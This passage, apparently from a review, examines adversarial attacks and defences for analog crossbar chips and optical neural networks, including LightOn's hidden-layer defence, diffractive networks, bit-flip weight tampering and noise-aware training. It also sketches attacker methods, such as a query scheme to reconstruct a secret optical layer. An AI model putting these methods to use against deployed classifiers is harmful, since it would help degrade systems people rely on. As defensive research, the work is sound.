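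An attacker who can alter the stored weights doesn't have to wait for a chip whose errors happen to help. Lv and colleagues also describe EFI, an attack that changes a few weights so that the chip misclassifies one chosen image and works nearly normally on the rest. By exploiting errors already present on the chip, EFI needed to change 40 weights in the MNIST network and 20 in the CIFAR-10 network, compared with 1,170 and 198 for an existing method. It lowered accuracy by 0.5 and 0.9 points, respectively. EFI requires much more access than an attack that only submits images.

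In a simulated optical processor, a targeted search also found devices with larger errors than random testing did. Roy, Yoo and colleagues (2026) at the University of Illinois reported this in *Targeted Search Shows That Random-Device Testing Underestimates Worst-Case Error*. They studied neural operators, networks that learn to solve physical equations, here for fluid flow and heat transfer. They simulated four optical layers with eight adjustable properties each, such as the alignment and focus of the optics, and let all 32 vary within a tolerance. They trained 120 models and compared the worst of many random devices with the worst that the search could find.

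| Comparison | Error on the searched device, as a multiple |
|---|---|
| Worst of 200 random devices | 1.08 to 3.10, median 1.79 |
| Worst of 1,000 random devices | 1.06 to 2.71, median 1.63 |
| Worst device from uniform random sampling with the search's own budget (24 models) | 1.21 to 2.26 |

The searched device was worse than all 1,000 random devices for every model. For four models, the comparison was extended to 100,000 random devices, and none was as bad. The difference can matter in practice, since for 11 of the heat-exchanger models only the searched device had an error in mean pressure above 1%.

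These factors are small next to the near-total failures that Yan and colleagues found. The two studies measure different things, and a search over 32 settings gives an attacker fewer ways to do damage than a search over all of a network's weights. The Illinois results are also entirely simulated, with tolerances that the researchers call representative rather than measured.

### From one chip to another

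IBM's researchers argue that each chip's own errors block mass attacks, but they had only one chip to test. Huang, Jiang and Yu (2021) tested whether attacks transfer between simulated chips, using networks for CIFAR-10, in *Mitigating Adversarial Attack for Compute-in-Memory Accelerator Utilizing On-chip Finetune*.

The chips studied by Huang and colleagues differ in the offsets of their analog-to-digital converters, which are fixed once a chip is made. To compensate, they retrained the weights separately for each chip, which recovered most of the lost accuracy and also made the chips' weights differ. They then used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change to an input that causes a mistake, and it reduced accuracy to 0% on the chip it targeted. The table shows another chip's accuracy under the same attack, in percent, for the converters with the largest and smallest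 variation.

| Network and converter variation | No attack | Images from the original software | Images from the chip's own weights in exact software | Images from a different chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-8, largest | 89.39 | 73.95 | 83.43 | 62.10 |
| VGG-8, smallest | 91.46 | 74.40 | 51.22 | 64.30 |
| DenseNet-40, largest | 91.04 | 84.59 | 87.69 | 87.20 |
| DenseNet-40, smallest | 91.81 | 84.19 | 84.65 | 86.30 |

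The images from a different chip flipped about 30% of VGG-8's correct answers, but only 4% to 6% of DenseNet-40's. On VGG-8 they did more damage than images from the original software.

The column for the chip's own weights can be misleading, because an attacker who reads out these weights but ignores the converter offsets may have a poor copy of the chip. For DenseNet-40 with the largest variation, the copy was only 20% accurate before any attack. An attack that looks for the smallest change that causes an error therefore had little or nothing to alter in most images, and the real chip still classified those images correctly. When VGG-8's offsets were small and the copy was 90.5% accurate, attack images made using the copy did the most damage.

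Huang and colleagues' choice of attack probably also favours the defence. They did not test an attack that uses the whole budget, and Demontis and colleagues found that images from such attacks transfer better than images from smallest-change attacks.

Other evidence suggests that attacks transfer more. In the Purdue tests, attacks built on imitation networks or on the wrong crossbar model still did substantial damage, and IBM's attacks on a model of its chip also worked on the real one. Two chips programmed from the same file are more alike than a network and its imitation, because they have the same structure and, apart from hardware errors, the same weights.

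### Preparing one image for many chips

An attacker could prepare for unknown chips by averaging the gradient over many simulated ones, as in averaging over fresh noise. Let the gradient of chip c be g + h_c, where g is the part that all chips share and h_c is peculiar to that chip. If the individual parts are perpendicular to g and to one another, and each is r times as long as g, the cosine between the gradients of two chips is

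1 / (1 + r²)

and the cosine between g and any one chip's gradient is

1 / √(1 + r²)

For r = 0.5 these cosines are 0.80 and 0.89, and for r = 1 they are 0.50 and 0.71. If the attacker's budget limits the overall length of the change, the cosine is the share of a one-step attack's effect that carries over to another chip, so an image computed from g would work better on a new chip than one computed from a single other chip. As the differences between chips grow, the advantage of using g would grow, but so would its shortfall compared with an attack computed on the target chip itself.

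None of the chip studies tested an attack that averages over simulated devices to find bad inputs. The nearest experiment is from the Illinois researchers, who used such averaging to find bad tolerance settings. They first searched with a single draw of the remaining random manufacturing errors. In 116 of 120 models, the settings they found gave a larger average error on 20 new draws than the worst of 200 random devices. Searching on the average of eight draws raised the lowest ratio of the first error to the second from 0.67 to 0.77, but the same four models stayed below 1.

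Attacking a specific chip takes more information, and the amount depends on the attacker's access:

| What the attacker learns | Measurements | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| The total weight on each input of one layer (Merkel) | One power reading per input, or 784 for MNIST | Control of the inputs and a current measurement |
| All weights of a one-layer linear network (Merkel) | 784 queries for MNIST | Full output scores |
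| The actual weights of a crossbar on IBM's chip (Lammie and colleagues) | 2,000 random inputs per crossbar | Inputs and outputs of every crossbar |
| The faulty cells (Lv and colleagues) | A test of the memory array | Direct access to the array |

Someone who owns the device might manage several of these, while a customer of an online service normally gets only the outputs. The Purdue group's attack with imitation networks showed that outputs alone can be enough for an attack.

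Differences between chips may stop an attacker who has to fool one particular chip with a single image made on another, but an attacker who sends images to a thousand chips needs to fool only some of them. At the rates that Huang and colleagues measured, such an attack would make roughly 300 of the correct answers from a thousand VGG-8 chips wrong, or 40 to 60 for DenseNet-40, even though the images they used transferred weakly between chips.

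Much of the difference between their chips may also come from retraining each one separately. According to *Network Insensitivity to Parameter Noise via Parameter Attack During Training*, calibrating each device or training a network for each processor is expensive and impractical for commercial products. Manufacturers could avoid that expense by loading the same weights onto every chip, but the chips would probably be more alike, and an image that fools one would be more likely to fool the others.

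## Optical processors as a defence

An attacker who has measured a crossbar's conductances can compute better attacks on it. LightOn, a company in Paris, built a defence around an optical layer whose weights are meant to be too hard to measure. Two other ideas rest on different evidence. One is that optical networks are harder to fool simply because they compute with light. The other is that optical accelerators can withstand an attacker who alters the weights in their memory.

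### A layer whose weights nobody knows

Cappelli, Ohana and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness by Design through Analog Computing and Synthetic Gradients*, describe LightOn's defence. Its central part, the optical processing unit (OPU), sends a pattern of light through a material that scatters it. The light that reaches each point of the detector is a sum of contributions from every lit spot in the pattern, and the detector records its brightness. The result is

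m = |Ux|²

where x is a list of zeros and ones (spot off or on) and U is a matrix of complex numbers, which represent the strength and phase of each contribution. If one row of U is (1, i) and both spots are on, the reading is |1 + i|² = 2. With either spot on alone, it is 1.

The structure of the material determines the matrix U, which can be as large as a million by a million, so nobody chooses its values. LightOn knows that they follow a Gaussian distribution but not what they are. These random values stay the same from one run to the next, so the defence relies on their secrecy and not on fresh noise.

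VGG-16 ends in three fully connected layers, and Cappelli and colleagues replaced the middle one with the OPU. The layer before it turns the image's features into 512 on/off values, the OPU returns 8,000 brightness readings, and a final digital layer converts these into class scores.

An unknown layer is a problem for training, because backpropagation needs a layer's weights to pass the error down through it. The researchers used a method called direct feedback alignment, which skips the OPU and sends the final error e down through a fixed random matrix B instead. The layer below the OPU gets the error signal

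δ_i = (B e) ⊙ f′(a_i)

where a_i stands for that layer's sums before its nonlinear step f. The signal is arbitrary at first, but during training the weights adjust until it points in a roughly useful direction. The convolutional layers further down then learn by ordinary backpropagation from δ_i. The finished network was about as accurate on ordinary images as the original VGG-16.

### Tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

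The table shows the defence's effect on each type of attack. The query attacks could make up to 15,000 queries per image with a budget of 8/256. The figures for these attacks are shares of the images that the network classified correctly before the attack.

| Attack | OPU in the test | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD by an attacker who knows everything except U | Real | Accuracy 20 to 40 points higher, over both datasets | See left |
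| PGD images from a separate VGG-16 | Real | Accuracy 15 to 45 points higher | Accuracy 3 to 10 points higher |
| NES, which estimates the gradient from queries | Simulated | Success rate 5 points lower | About 1 point lower |
| Bandits, a more efficient version of NES | Simulated | 10 points lower | About 1 point lower |
| Parsimonious attack, a search without gradients | Simulated | Success rate 70% instead of 100% | 76% instead of 100% |

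Cappelli and colleagues call the PGD test in the first row white-box, but the attacker does not know the OPU's matrix U. They gave this attacker two ways around the OPU. The first reuses the feedback signal from training as an attack gradient. The second is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, which Athalye and colleagues used to break software defences. Here it replaces the on/off step with a smooth curve and U with a new random matrix R. The second way worked no better than the first, and Cappelli and colleagues conclude that hiding parameters protects against a method that defeats defences based on hiding gradients.

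That conclusion is too strong, because R is unrelated to U. Two unrelated directions in a space of 512 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√512, or 0.04, so the substitute gradient is almost useless once it reaches the layer below the OPU. Athalye and colleagues, by contrast, relied on approximations close to the real defence.

An attacker who can run the OPU doesn't need an approximation. They can flip each of its 512 inputs in turn and measure how much the loss changes, which takes 512 runs and doesn't require learning any entry of U. Ordinary backpropagation then gives the gradient with respect to the image. A 50-step PGD attack, the length used in these tests, would take 25,600 runs per image. Cappelli and colleagues did not test this kind of attack.

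Secrecy also does not protect against query attacks. The best of them fooled the defended network on 70% of the CIFAR-10 images it had classified correctly, so its adversarial accuracy was at most 30%. In tests by Athalye and colleagues, adversarial training kept 47% accuracy at about the same perturbation budget. The comparison is rough because the networks differ, but the LightOn researchers themselves wrote later in 2021 that hidden parameters alone fall short of adversarial training.

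### Which part of the defence did the work

Because hidden weights can't explain the results against query attacks and transferred attacks, Cappelli and colleagues tested the parts of the defence separately on CIFAR-10. They trained all versions with the feedback method to similar accuracy. The first two results columns in the table give the drop in the attack's success rate.

| Parts of the defence | Gradient-estimating query attacks | Parsimonious attack | Transferred PGD images |
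|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback training only | No protection | Baseline | Strong protection |
| With the on/off step | About 5 points | 20 points | No loss of protection |
| With the random projection | About 5 points | Almost none | Less protection |
| With both | 20 points | 40 points | In between |

The protection against query attacks came from combining the on/off step with the random projection. A computer can do both, and did so in these tests, which simulated the OPU. The combination may make the network harder to fool, or it may only make adversarial examples harder to find. Cappelli and colleagues lean towards the second explanation for the on/off step, which they say makes the loss harder to navigate even for gradient-free methods. Success rates levelled off within 15,000 queries, but a search designed for the on/off layer might still do better.

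The training method alone protected against adversarial images transferred from another network, and adding the optical layer reduced that protection. The researchers suggest that feedback training produces different features from backpropagation, so images that exploit the usual features transfer poorly. Their attacker trained the source network with backpropagation. An attacker who trained it with feedback signals, or trained it to imitate the target's outputs as in the Purdue ensemble attack, would pose a greater threat.

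In one version, two defended networks had the same structure, but the one that resisted transferred attacks better was less accurate on ordinary CIFAR-10 images (about 80%, compared with about 85%).

### ROPUST

Later in 2021, Cappelli, Launay and colleagues (2021), in *ROPUST*, combined the OPU with adversarial training. They took nine networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of defended image classifiers, and kept their convolutional layers unchanged. In place of each network's final classifier they put a fully connected layer, the on/off step, the OPU and a new output layer:

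scores = softmax( W₃ |U · sign(W₁ h)|² )

where h stands for the features from the frozen layers, W₁ and W₃ for the two trained layers, and softmax turns the outputs into probabilities. Training W₁ and W₃ on ordinary images took about ten minutes on one graphics card.

The researchers tested the networks on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. It consists of two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, an attack that looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and the Square Attack. AutoAttack runs them in turn, each only on the images that the network still classifies correctly after the earlier attacks. For the gradient attacks, the attacker again used a random matrix in place of the unknown U.

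ROPUST raised adversarial accuracy for all nine networks and reduced accuracy on ordinary images for only one. The gains were also significant when the attacker computed the adversarial images on the original network and transferred them. These nine networks are better starting points than an undefended VGG-16 because their frozen layers already resist attack, so a good deal of the protection should remain if the optical part fails.

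Cappelli and colleagues looked for the source of the extra protection by removing one component at a time in simulation, using a ResNet-18. Against PGD, accuracy fell sharply if the attacker knew U or if backpropagation replaced feedback training. Removing the on/off step or the squaring made no difference. The backpropagation result is hard to interpret because that change also meant removing the on/off step. Against transferred images, removing components had little effect, so the extra protection there probably comes from replacing the classifier and not from anything optical.

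No component of ROPUST accounted for its gain against the Square Attack. The researchers got the same gain by removing the optical module and retraining the network's ordinary final layer from scratch on ordinary images, which took a few minutes of digital computation. They call this result unexplained. The new layer may give scores that guide the attack's random search less well.

### Recovering or imitating the hidden layer

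Someone with access to the OPU can estimate U from its inputs and outputs. For a matrix with 10,000 inputs and 100,000 outputs, Cappelli and colleagues report 72 minutes of computation for a relative error of 32% and 19 hours for 8%, since halving the error quadruples the time. The computation time also grows in proportion to the number of outputs M and to N log N for N inputs.

Those times are for a much larger matrix than the defended network's, which had 512 inputs and 8,000 outputs. By the same scaling, recovering the smaller matrix would take about 360 times less work, or 12 seconds for an error of 32% and 3 minutes for 8%, plus time for fixed steps such as calibration. A matrix of a million by a million would take about 75 days to recover with a 32% error, and storing it would take 8 terabytes. Size can therefore be an obstacle, but it wasn't one in these experiments.

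The owner can also change the matrix, for example by changing the wavelength of the light, and then retrain only the classifier. This helps only if the owner changes each matrix before an attacker can finish recovering it.

Cappelli and colleagues tested in ROPUST how much an attacker gains from an imperfect copy. They modelled the attacker's matrix as a mixture,

U′ = αU + (1 − α)R

for some share of the columns, with the rest random, and used U′ in the backward pass of PGD. The attack went from weak to strong abruptly as α and the share of known columns grew, and even crude knowledge seemed to be enough. At α = 0.5, for example, U′ has a cosine of only about 0.71 with U. The researchers then ran a leading recovery algorithm and found that its results lay on the safe side of this jump. ROPUST lost some of its protection but remained more robust than the original networks. Their explanation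 is that such algorithms look for a matrix that reproduces the OPU's outputs, which need not be close to U itself.

An attacker, though, mainly needs to reproduce the outputs. Multiplying the row (1, i) by i gives (i, −1), which differs in every entry but produces the same brightness, and the same gradient of the brightness, for every input. An entry-by-entry comparison of matrices would make the second row look like a poor copy, but it works perfectly in an attack that differentiates the whole formula |U′x|². It would be a poor copy for an attack that only inserts U′ in place of U.

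The phases are not even necessary. For a row u, the reading with only input i on is |u_i|², and with inputs i and j on it is

|u_i|² + |u_j|² + 2 Re(u_i* u_j)

where Re takes the real part and the star marks the complex conjugate. These two kinds of reading contain everything that the gradient depends on. With 512 inputs there are 512 single inputs and 130,816 pairs, so 131,328 runs would give an attacker a usable copy of the whole layer, because each run returns all 8,000 outputs at once. One or two lit spots give a dim signal, and detector noise and 8-bit rounding would make the estimates rough, so a real attacker would need more runs or better patterns. Neither LightOn paper reports an attack along these lines.

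An attacker who knew U would still face the on/off step, which a smooth approximation can bypass, and any changes that feedback training made to the features. In ROPUST, the attacker would also face the adversarial training of the frozen layers, which does not involve optics.

### Attacks on optical networks

LightOn's network is mostly digital. Other researchers have attacked networks that use light to compute weighted sums with trained weights, and found that these networks are not inherently immune to adversarial attacks.

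Jiao, Song and Xiang (2022), in *Adversarial attacks on an optical neural network*, used a mesh of interferometers as a single-layer classifier, which multiplies the 784 pixels of an image by a 10 × 784 matrix. The mesh handles one 4 × 4 block at a time, so it changes its phase settings 490 times to cover the matrix. The classifier was 91.3% accurate on MNIST and 83.5% on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of pictures of clothes.

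Their attack starts from an image of class k and picks the class l with the second-highest score. It then looks for an image x̂ that minimises

y_k − y_l + γ Σ_m (x̄_m − x_m)²

with x̄ the altered image, y_k and y_l the two class scores and γ a penalty on changing the pixels. Because the classifier is linear, the best change has a simple form:

x̄_m − x_m = (w_lm − w_km) / (2γ)

The faint pattern the attacker adds depends on the two classes, not on the image, so the same pattern can be added to every 4 that looks a little like a 9. With γ = 2, the attack changed the answer for 84% of 200 correctly classified digits and 88% of 200 pictures of clothes. When the attacker had to produce a particular wrong class, with γ = 1, the attack succeeded on 61.87% of digits and 50% of clothes.

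The attack has no fixed perturbation budget. If the weights lie between 0 and 1, as they do after the scaling that Jiao and colleagues describe, the formula limits the change to any pixel to 0.25 at γ = 2. This is large compared with the budgets in the crossbar studies, although it is a common size for MNIST. The paper describes no laboratory set-up, and the attack uses the exact weight matrix. The paper shows that doing the sums with interferometers doesn't protect a classifier, but it doesn't show how the errors of a real mesh would affect the attack.

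In a diffractive network, light passes through a series of patterned layers. Each pixel of a layer spreads light onto many pixels of the next, and training sets how each pixel changes the light. A camera measures the brightness of one region for each class, and the brightest region gives the answer. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks of Diffractive Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Li and Yu applied FGSM to a simulated network of this kind with three layers of 200 × 200 pixels. Their attacks changed the brightness of the incoming light, its phase, or both. With ε = 0.1, on a scale where brightness runs from 0 to 1, each attack reduced accuracy on MNIST from 95.4% to about 20%.

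With larger budgets, accuracy went back up, as the table shows in percent:

| ε | Phase | Brightness | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.0 | 50.4 | 60.8 |
| 2 | 51.3 | 50.4 | 63.0 |
| 3 | 57.5 | 50.4 | 63.6 |
| 4 | 58.1 | 50.4 | 63.7 |

By the checks of Carlini and colleagues, this is a sign of a flaw in the attack. Li and Yu trace the effect to clamping, which limits every value to the range that the light source and modulators can produce. FGSM takes one large step, so at high ε nearly every value ends up at one end of its range. The attack then loses much of the information in the gradient, but the network is no more robust at ε = 4 than at ε = 0.1.

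Li and Yu also suggest carrying out such an attack on a real object, with grey dots to change the brightness and a thin transparent film of varying thickness to change the phase.

The Utah group then built a diffractive network, described in *Physics-aware Complex-valued Adversarial Machine Learning in Reconfigurable Diffractive All-optical Neural Network* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022). They sent a green laser through four liquid-crystal panels, one for the image and three for the trained layers. They measured how the panels change the light and built a simulation from the results. When they trained the network with a simpler model of diffraction, the real device turned a handwritten 1 into a random pattern. When they trained it with the simulation based on measurements, the device and the simulation both reached 95% accuracy on a task with three digits.

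An attacker needs an equally good model, and the simulation was good enough. The attack computes a gradient through the simulation and turns on background pixels that, according to the gradient, would raise the loss. It leaves the digit's pixels unchanged so that people can still read it. The table gives the network's accuracy in percent on three-class tasks, where guessing gives 33%.

| Classes | Before the attack | After the attack |
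|---|---|---|
| Digits 1, 2, 7 | 98 | 44 |
| Digits 0, 1, 2 | 98 | 63 |
| Digits 0, 3, 7 | 98 | 81 |
| Digits 0, 5, 9 | 97 | 77 |
| Digits 1, 5, 8 | 95 | 41 |
| Digits 3, 4, 5 | 93 | 49 |
| Trousers, pullovers, trainers | 97 | 72 |

These accuracies appear to come from the simulation. Chen and colleagues demonstrated the attack on the device with representative images. An altered 1 produced the brightest spot in the region for 2, as the simulation had predicted. For images of clothes, the correct region sometimes stayed brightest on the device, though by a smaller margin. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the low total brightness and to distortion from converting the pictures to pure black and white.

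The numbers are not comparable with those for crossbars. The attack can switch any number of pixels, each by the full range, so it is stronger than one that can change each pixel by only a few 255ths of that range. However, it is weaker than PGD because it takes only one step. The drop is much smaller for 0, 3 and 7 than for 1, 5 and 8, but this difference could be due to the attack as much as the network.

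Chen and colleagues ran similar attacks on two digital networks and found that each type of network made different mistakes. The attacks pushed one digital network's answers towards 2 and the other's towards 1, while the diffractive network's mistakes followed a different pattern. The researchers don't claim that the optical network is harder to fool.

### Tampering with stored weights

*The Unlikely Hero* (Lu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) describes the imperfections of photonic networks in its subtitle as a "built-in defender against adversarial attacks". The paper deals with attacks on the network's weights, not on the input images. In a bit-flip attack, an attacker changes individual bits of the weights in the accelerator's electronic memory, and the network then makes mistakes on everyone's ordinary inputs.

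In the tests, the attacker knows the network and can run it forwards and backwards on the chip with a small batch of images. After each bit flip, the attacker recomputes the gradient to find the next most damaging bit, and flips up to 100 bits in total. Flipping a weight's top bit usually does the most damage. For example, an 8-bit weight of 3, stored as 00000011, becomes −125 when its top bit changes, a jump of half the range.

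The defence uses the way some optical accelerators set the brightness of a beam, which is to split the modulator into equal segments and switch on as many as the weight requires. Each weight then corresponds to a row of ones followed by zeros, known as a unary code, and flipping any single bit changes the value by only one step. An 8-bit weight needs 255 bits in this form, so Lu and colleagues convert only the most vulnerable weights and leave out the redundant part of each code. Protecting 0.2% of the weights this way increased memory use by 1.07%, compared with 6.70% for the full code.

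The defence also includes a repair step called weight locking. The accelerator keeps a checksum of the top bits for each group of weights. If the checksum no longer matches, the accelerator resets the whole group to stored typical values, which cause less damage than the corrupted ones. An earlier method reset such groups to zero.

The table gives the percentage accuracy of a VGG-8 network on CIFAR-10 under bit-flip attacks of different strengths. Without an attack, the networks were between 86% and 88% accurate.

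| Protection | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| None, 8-bit weights | 32.89 | 13.52 |
| None, 4-bit weights | 75.85 | 59.87 |
| Training with noise, 8-bit | 55.88 | 26.14 |
| Resetting corrupted groups to zero, 8-bit | 48.59 | 18.68 |
| Unary code for 0.2% of the weights, 8-bit | 83.27 | 78.86 |
| Weight locking alone, 8-bit | 82.76 | 78.36 |
| Unary code and weight locking, 8-bit | 86.73 | 86.08 |

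Either the code or the locking alone raises the average accuracy by about 50 points, and together they bring it within about 1.3 points of the accuracy without an attack. Noise did not contribute to this gain, because the simulated accelerator added random error with a standard deviation of 0.005 to the weights in every test. The unprotected 8-bit network fell to 32.89% even with this noise.

Lu and colleagues also tested whether noise could act as a defence. Raising the noise's standard deviation from 0.005 to 0.03 lowered the network's accuracy without an attack from 87.58% to 74.69%. Under the strongest attack, accuracy was 13.52% with the smallest noise and 18.10% with the largest, with no steady trend in between. The attacker also didn't need to average out the noise. For a fixed number of runs on the chip, accuracy averaged 26.08% when the attacker computed each gradient once and 42.44%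 when the attacker averaged three runs per gradient, because the extra runs didn't improve the gradient enough to make up for using up the fixed number.

Low precision is the useful imperfection in this work, and it helps with storage. Digital chips can also store weights in 4 bits and keep checksums. The advantage specific to optics is that some modulators accept the unary code without conversion. None of this protects against adversarial images, which leave the weights unchanged, so the checksum cannot detect them.

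*SafeLight* (2025) also covers attacks on optical accelerators, and reports ways to recover the accuracy that they cost.

### Measurements on physical devices

No optical experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to report adversarial accuracy measured on a physical device. Papers on optical networks from these years often report "robustness", meaning tolerance to the hardware's own errors. *Inverse-designed nanophotonic neural network accelerators for ultra-compact optical computing* (2025) describes a working chip that classifies medical images and tolerates phase errors in the incoming light well, because its answer depends mainly on which light signals are strongest. *Comparative Robustness of Mach–Zehnder and Microring Photonic Matrix Multipliers Under Laser RIN* (2026) simulates fluctuations in laser brightness and slow thermal drift of 0.5% to 20%, and measures their effect on CIFAR-10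 accuracy. The roadmap by Brunner and colleagues, with contributions from more than 40 research teams, has sections on noise and on training with noise but none on adversarial attacks.

The closest physical measurements are still those from 2021, when LightOn's researchers ran their PGD and transfer tests on a real OPU. The OPU served as one fixed random layer in a digital network. There is no equivalent of IBM's chip-in-the-loop attack experiment for an optical processor that holds trained weights. Such an experiment would need an attacker who averages over shot and detector noise, and it could vary the laser power to change the noise level on the same device.

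## Training with noise, adversarial training and better hardware

Engineers usually train a network to tolerate a chip's errors before they put it on the chip, and this training changes how the network behaves on any hardware. IBM's retrained network was harder to fool than the original even when both ran in software without hardware errors. Some of the robustness that researchers attribute to analog chips may therefore come from the training and would carry over to a digital chip.

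### How training for errors flattens a network

Hardware-aware training simulates the chip's errors in each forward pass and adjusts the weights until the network gives the right answers in spite of them. Let z be the weighted sums in one layer, and suppose that the hardware adds a random error n_j, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of s, to each sum z_j. If the errors are small and independent, the average loss is about

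E[L(z + n)] ≈ L(z) + (s²/2) Σ_j ∂²L/∂z_j²

The second derivatives measure curvature, which is how sharply the loss bends upwards as a sum changes. Training on noisy sums lowers the whole expression, so it favours weights that give less curvature. Suppose the loss is at a minimum with respect to one sum and has a curvature of 100 there. An attacker who shifts the sum by 0.2 raises the loss by ½ × 100 × 0.2², or 2. If training reduces the curvature to 25, the same shift raises the loss by 0.5.

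The benefit is limited because attacks can shift the sums much further than hardware errors do. For example, a layer might sum all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, with weights of average size m and every input value at 0.5. Random weight errors with a standard deviation of 0.1m would typically shift this sum by about 2.8m. An attacker could shift it by 12m by changing each input value by up to 1/255, and by 96m with changes of up to 8/255. The gap is smaller in a convolutional layer, whose sums cover small patches of the image, but an attacker can shift thousands of these sums in harmful directions, while hardware errors shift them in random directions.

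Hardware-aware training teaches a network to tolerate the chip's errors, so it should also weaken the protection those errors give. In tests by Gao and colleagues, random software defences stopped working once the network had learned to tolerate the randomness. Hardware-aware training can therefore make a network harder to fool in general and still reduce the advantage of running it on an analog chip.

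### Stuck devices and measured noise

In *Nonideality-aware training makes memristive networks more robust to adversarial attacks* (preprint October 2024; *APL Machine Learning*, February 2025), Joksas, Muñoz-González and colleagues simulated a neural network built from memristors. These are memory devices whose conductance is set with voltage pulses. The network classified pictures of clothes from Fashion-MNIST. It had 784 inputs, 32 hidden units and ten outputs, and used two memristors for each weight. In the faulty versions, 10% or 20% of the memristors, chosen at random, were stuck at their lowest conductance.

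A stuck device can greatly change a weight. In the paper's example storage scheme, a weight of zero puts both devices halfway between their lowest and highest conductance. If the device for positive values is stuck at the lowest conductance, a weight w becomes (w − w_max)/2, where w_max is the largest weight. With w_max = 1, a weight of 0.2 becomes −0.4. When 20% of the devices are stuck, 36% of the weights have at least one stuck device.

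During training, Joksas and colleagues drew a new random set of stuck devices at every step, so the network could not learn to work around particular faults. On faulty hardware, networks trained this way were more accurate than ordinary ones, both without an attack and at every FGSM attack strength tested. The fault rate used in training did not have to match the hardware's. Networks trained for 20% stuck devices did better on hardware with 10% than networks trained for 10%.

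Joksas and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that random faults act like noise injection, which is known to smooth networks. But retraining also recovered accuracy on ordinary images, which accounts for part of the retrained networks' lead under attack. The attack was also not adaptive, since it took a single step computed on an ideal network without stuck devices. Joksas and colleagues justify this by noting that each chip has different faults and that finding them may require physical access. VADER, which targets a chip's known faults, shows how much an attacker can gain from that access.

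They also argue for getting the training right before a chip is sold, because setting the conductances often requires special equipment and it may be impossible to update a network in the field. If someone discovers a weakness, the manufacturer might have to recall the product.

In *Improving the accuracy and robustness of RRAM-based in-memory computing*, Cherupally, Meng and colleagues (2022) trained networks with errors measured on real chips. These chips multiply 64 inputs by 64 weights, each +1 or −1, and add the products, so the correct sum lies between −64 and 64. A converter outputs one of only eight levels. The researchers sent 128,000 random inputs through the hardware and recorded how often each correct sum produced each level. In training and testing, their simulation drew a level at random using the frequencies measured for the correct sum.

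They repeated the accuracy tests with records from three chips. The table gives ResNet-18's average accuracy across the three chips, in percent, on ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

| Precision of the network | Exact software | Simulated chip, ordinary training | Simulated chip, training with measured noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 89.24 | 82.10 | 87.22 |
| 2 bits | 90.24 | 81.14 | 87.55 |
| 4 bits | 92.81 | 79.39 | 90.88 |

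In the narrower robustness test, the attacker trained a full-precision network to imitate the target, ran PGD on the imitation and used the resulting images against the target. Adding the measured noise to training and inference raised accuracy under this attack by up to about 6%, and combining it with adversarial training raised accuracy by up to 25%. The text doesn't include a perturbation budget, so these gains aren't comparable with those in other studies. Because the noise was present in both training and inference, it's unclear how much of the 6% came from each. Much of the 25% probably comes from adversarial training, which also works on digital hardware.

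Cherupally and colleagues chose this attack because the converter's steps hide the gradient from an attacker who works directly on the target. That is a sensible precaution against gradient masking, but the result then depends on how closely the imitation matches the target. They could have run a stronger test by attacking the target directly with the smooth substitute for the converter's gradient that they had already used in training, averaging it over many draws of the noise.

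The simulation may also be more random than the chips, because the record includes both fixed errors and read noise, and the simulation redraws both at every multiplication.

### Adversarially trained networks on crossbars

Adversarial training is the strongest software defence in common use, so engineers would want to combine it with any protection the hardware gives. Tao and colleagues tested the combination on two of the Purdue group's simulated crossbars, with non-ideality factors of 0.14 and 0.26. They used narrow and wide versions of a ResNet-10 for CIFAR-10 and of a ResNet-20 for CIFAR-100. They trained each design once normally and four times adversarially, with training budgets of 2/255, 4/255, 6/255 and 8/255.

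The adversarially trained networks lost more accuracy on ordinary images than ordinary networks did when run on the crossbars. On the more exact crossbar, they lost an average of 6.2 points, compared with 3.4 for ordinary networks. On the less exact one, they lost 10.3 points, compared with 6.4. The largest loss was 20.12 points, for a narrow ResNet-20 trained at 4/255.

The table gives percentages for the narrow networks in exact software and on the less exact crossbar. The attacker has the exact weights but doesn't know about the crossbar, and runs PGD for 50 steps.

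| Images and training | No attack, software / crossbar | PGD at 2/255, software / crossbar | PGD at 8/255, software / crossbar |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 89.85 / 86.51 | 1.02 / 6.53 | about 0 / about 0 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial at 2/255 | 84.55 / 75.98 | 69.42 / 66.26 | 16.20 / 27.79 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial at 6/255 | 75.22 / 69.27 | 67.25 / 62.88 | 37.69 / 42.20 |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 67.44 / 57.92 | 0.45 / 5.99 | about 0 / about 0 |
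| CIFAR-100, adversarial at 2/255 | 59.81 / 45.55 | 42.52 / 37.06 | 7.73 / 14.52 |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial at 6/255 | 49.00 / 33.33 | 41.39 / 29.46 | 20.12 / 18.21 |

Tao and colleagues conclude that the crossbar helps an adversarially trained network only when the attack's budget is larger than the training budget. When the attack's budget is smaller, the attacked images resemble the ones the network trained on, so it handles them much like ordinary images and the hardware errors only reduce accuracy. When the attack's budget is larger, the attack starts to fool the software network, but the same images may not fool the slightly different network on the crossbar. In the last row of the table, however, the crossbar lowered accuracy by 1.91 points even though the attack's budget of 8/255 was larger than the training budget of 6/255.

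The group traced the fragility to the later layers. For 1,000 images, they compared each layer's sums in software with the same sums on the crossbar. In most later layers, the error was larger relative to the signal in adversarially trained networks than in ordinary ones. Part of the explanation is a quantity called the layer cushion,

μ = ‖A v‖ / ( ‖A‖_F ‖v‖ )

where v is the layer's input, A its weights, and ‖A‖_F the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The cushion is small when a sum's positive and negative terms mostly cancel. With weights of 1 and 1 and two inputs of 1, the sum is 2 and μ is 1. With weights of 1 and −1 and inputs of 1 and 0.5, the sum is 0.5 and μ is about 0.32. An error of 0.1 is 5% of the first sum and 20% of the second. Adversarially trained networks had smaller cushions in the later layers.

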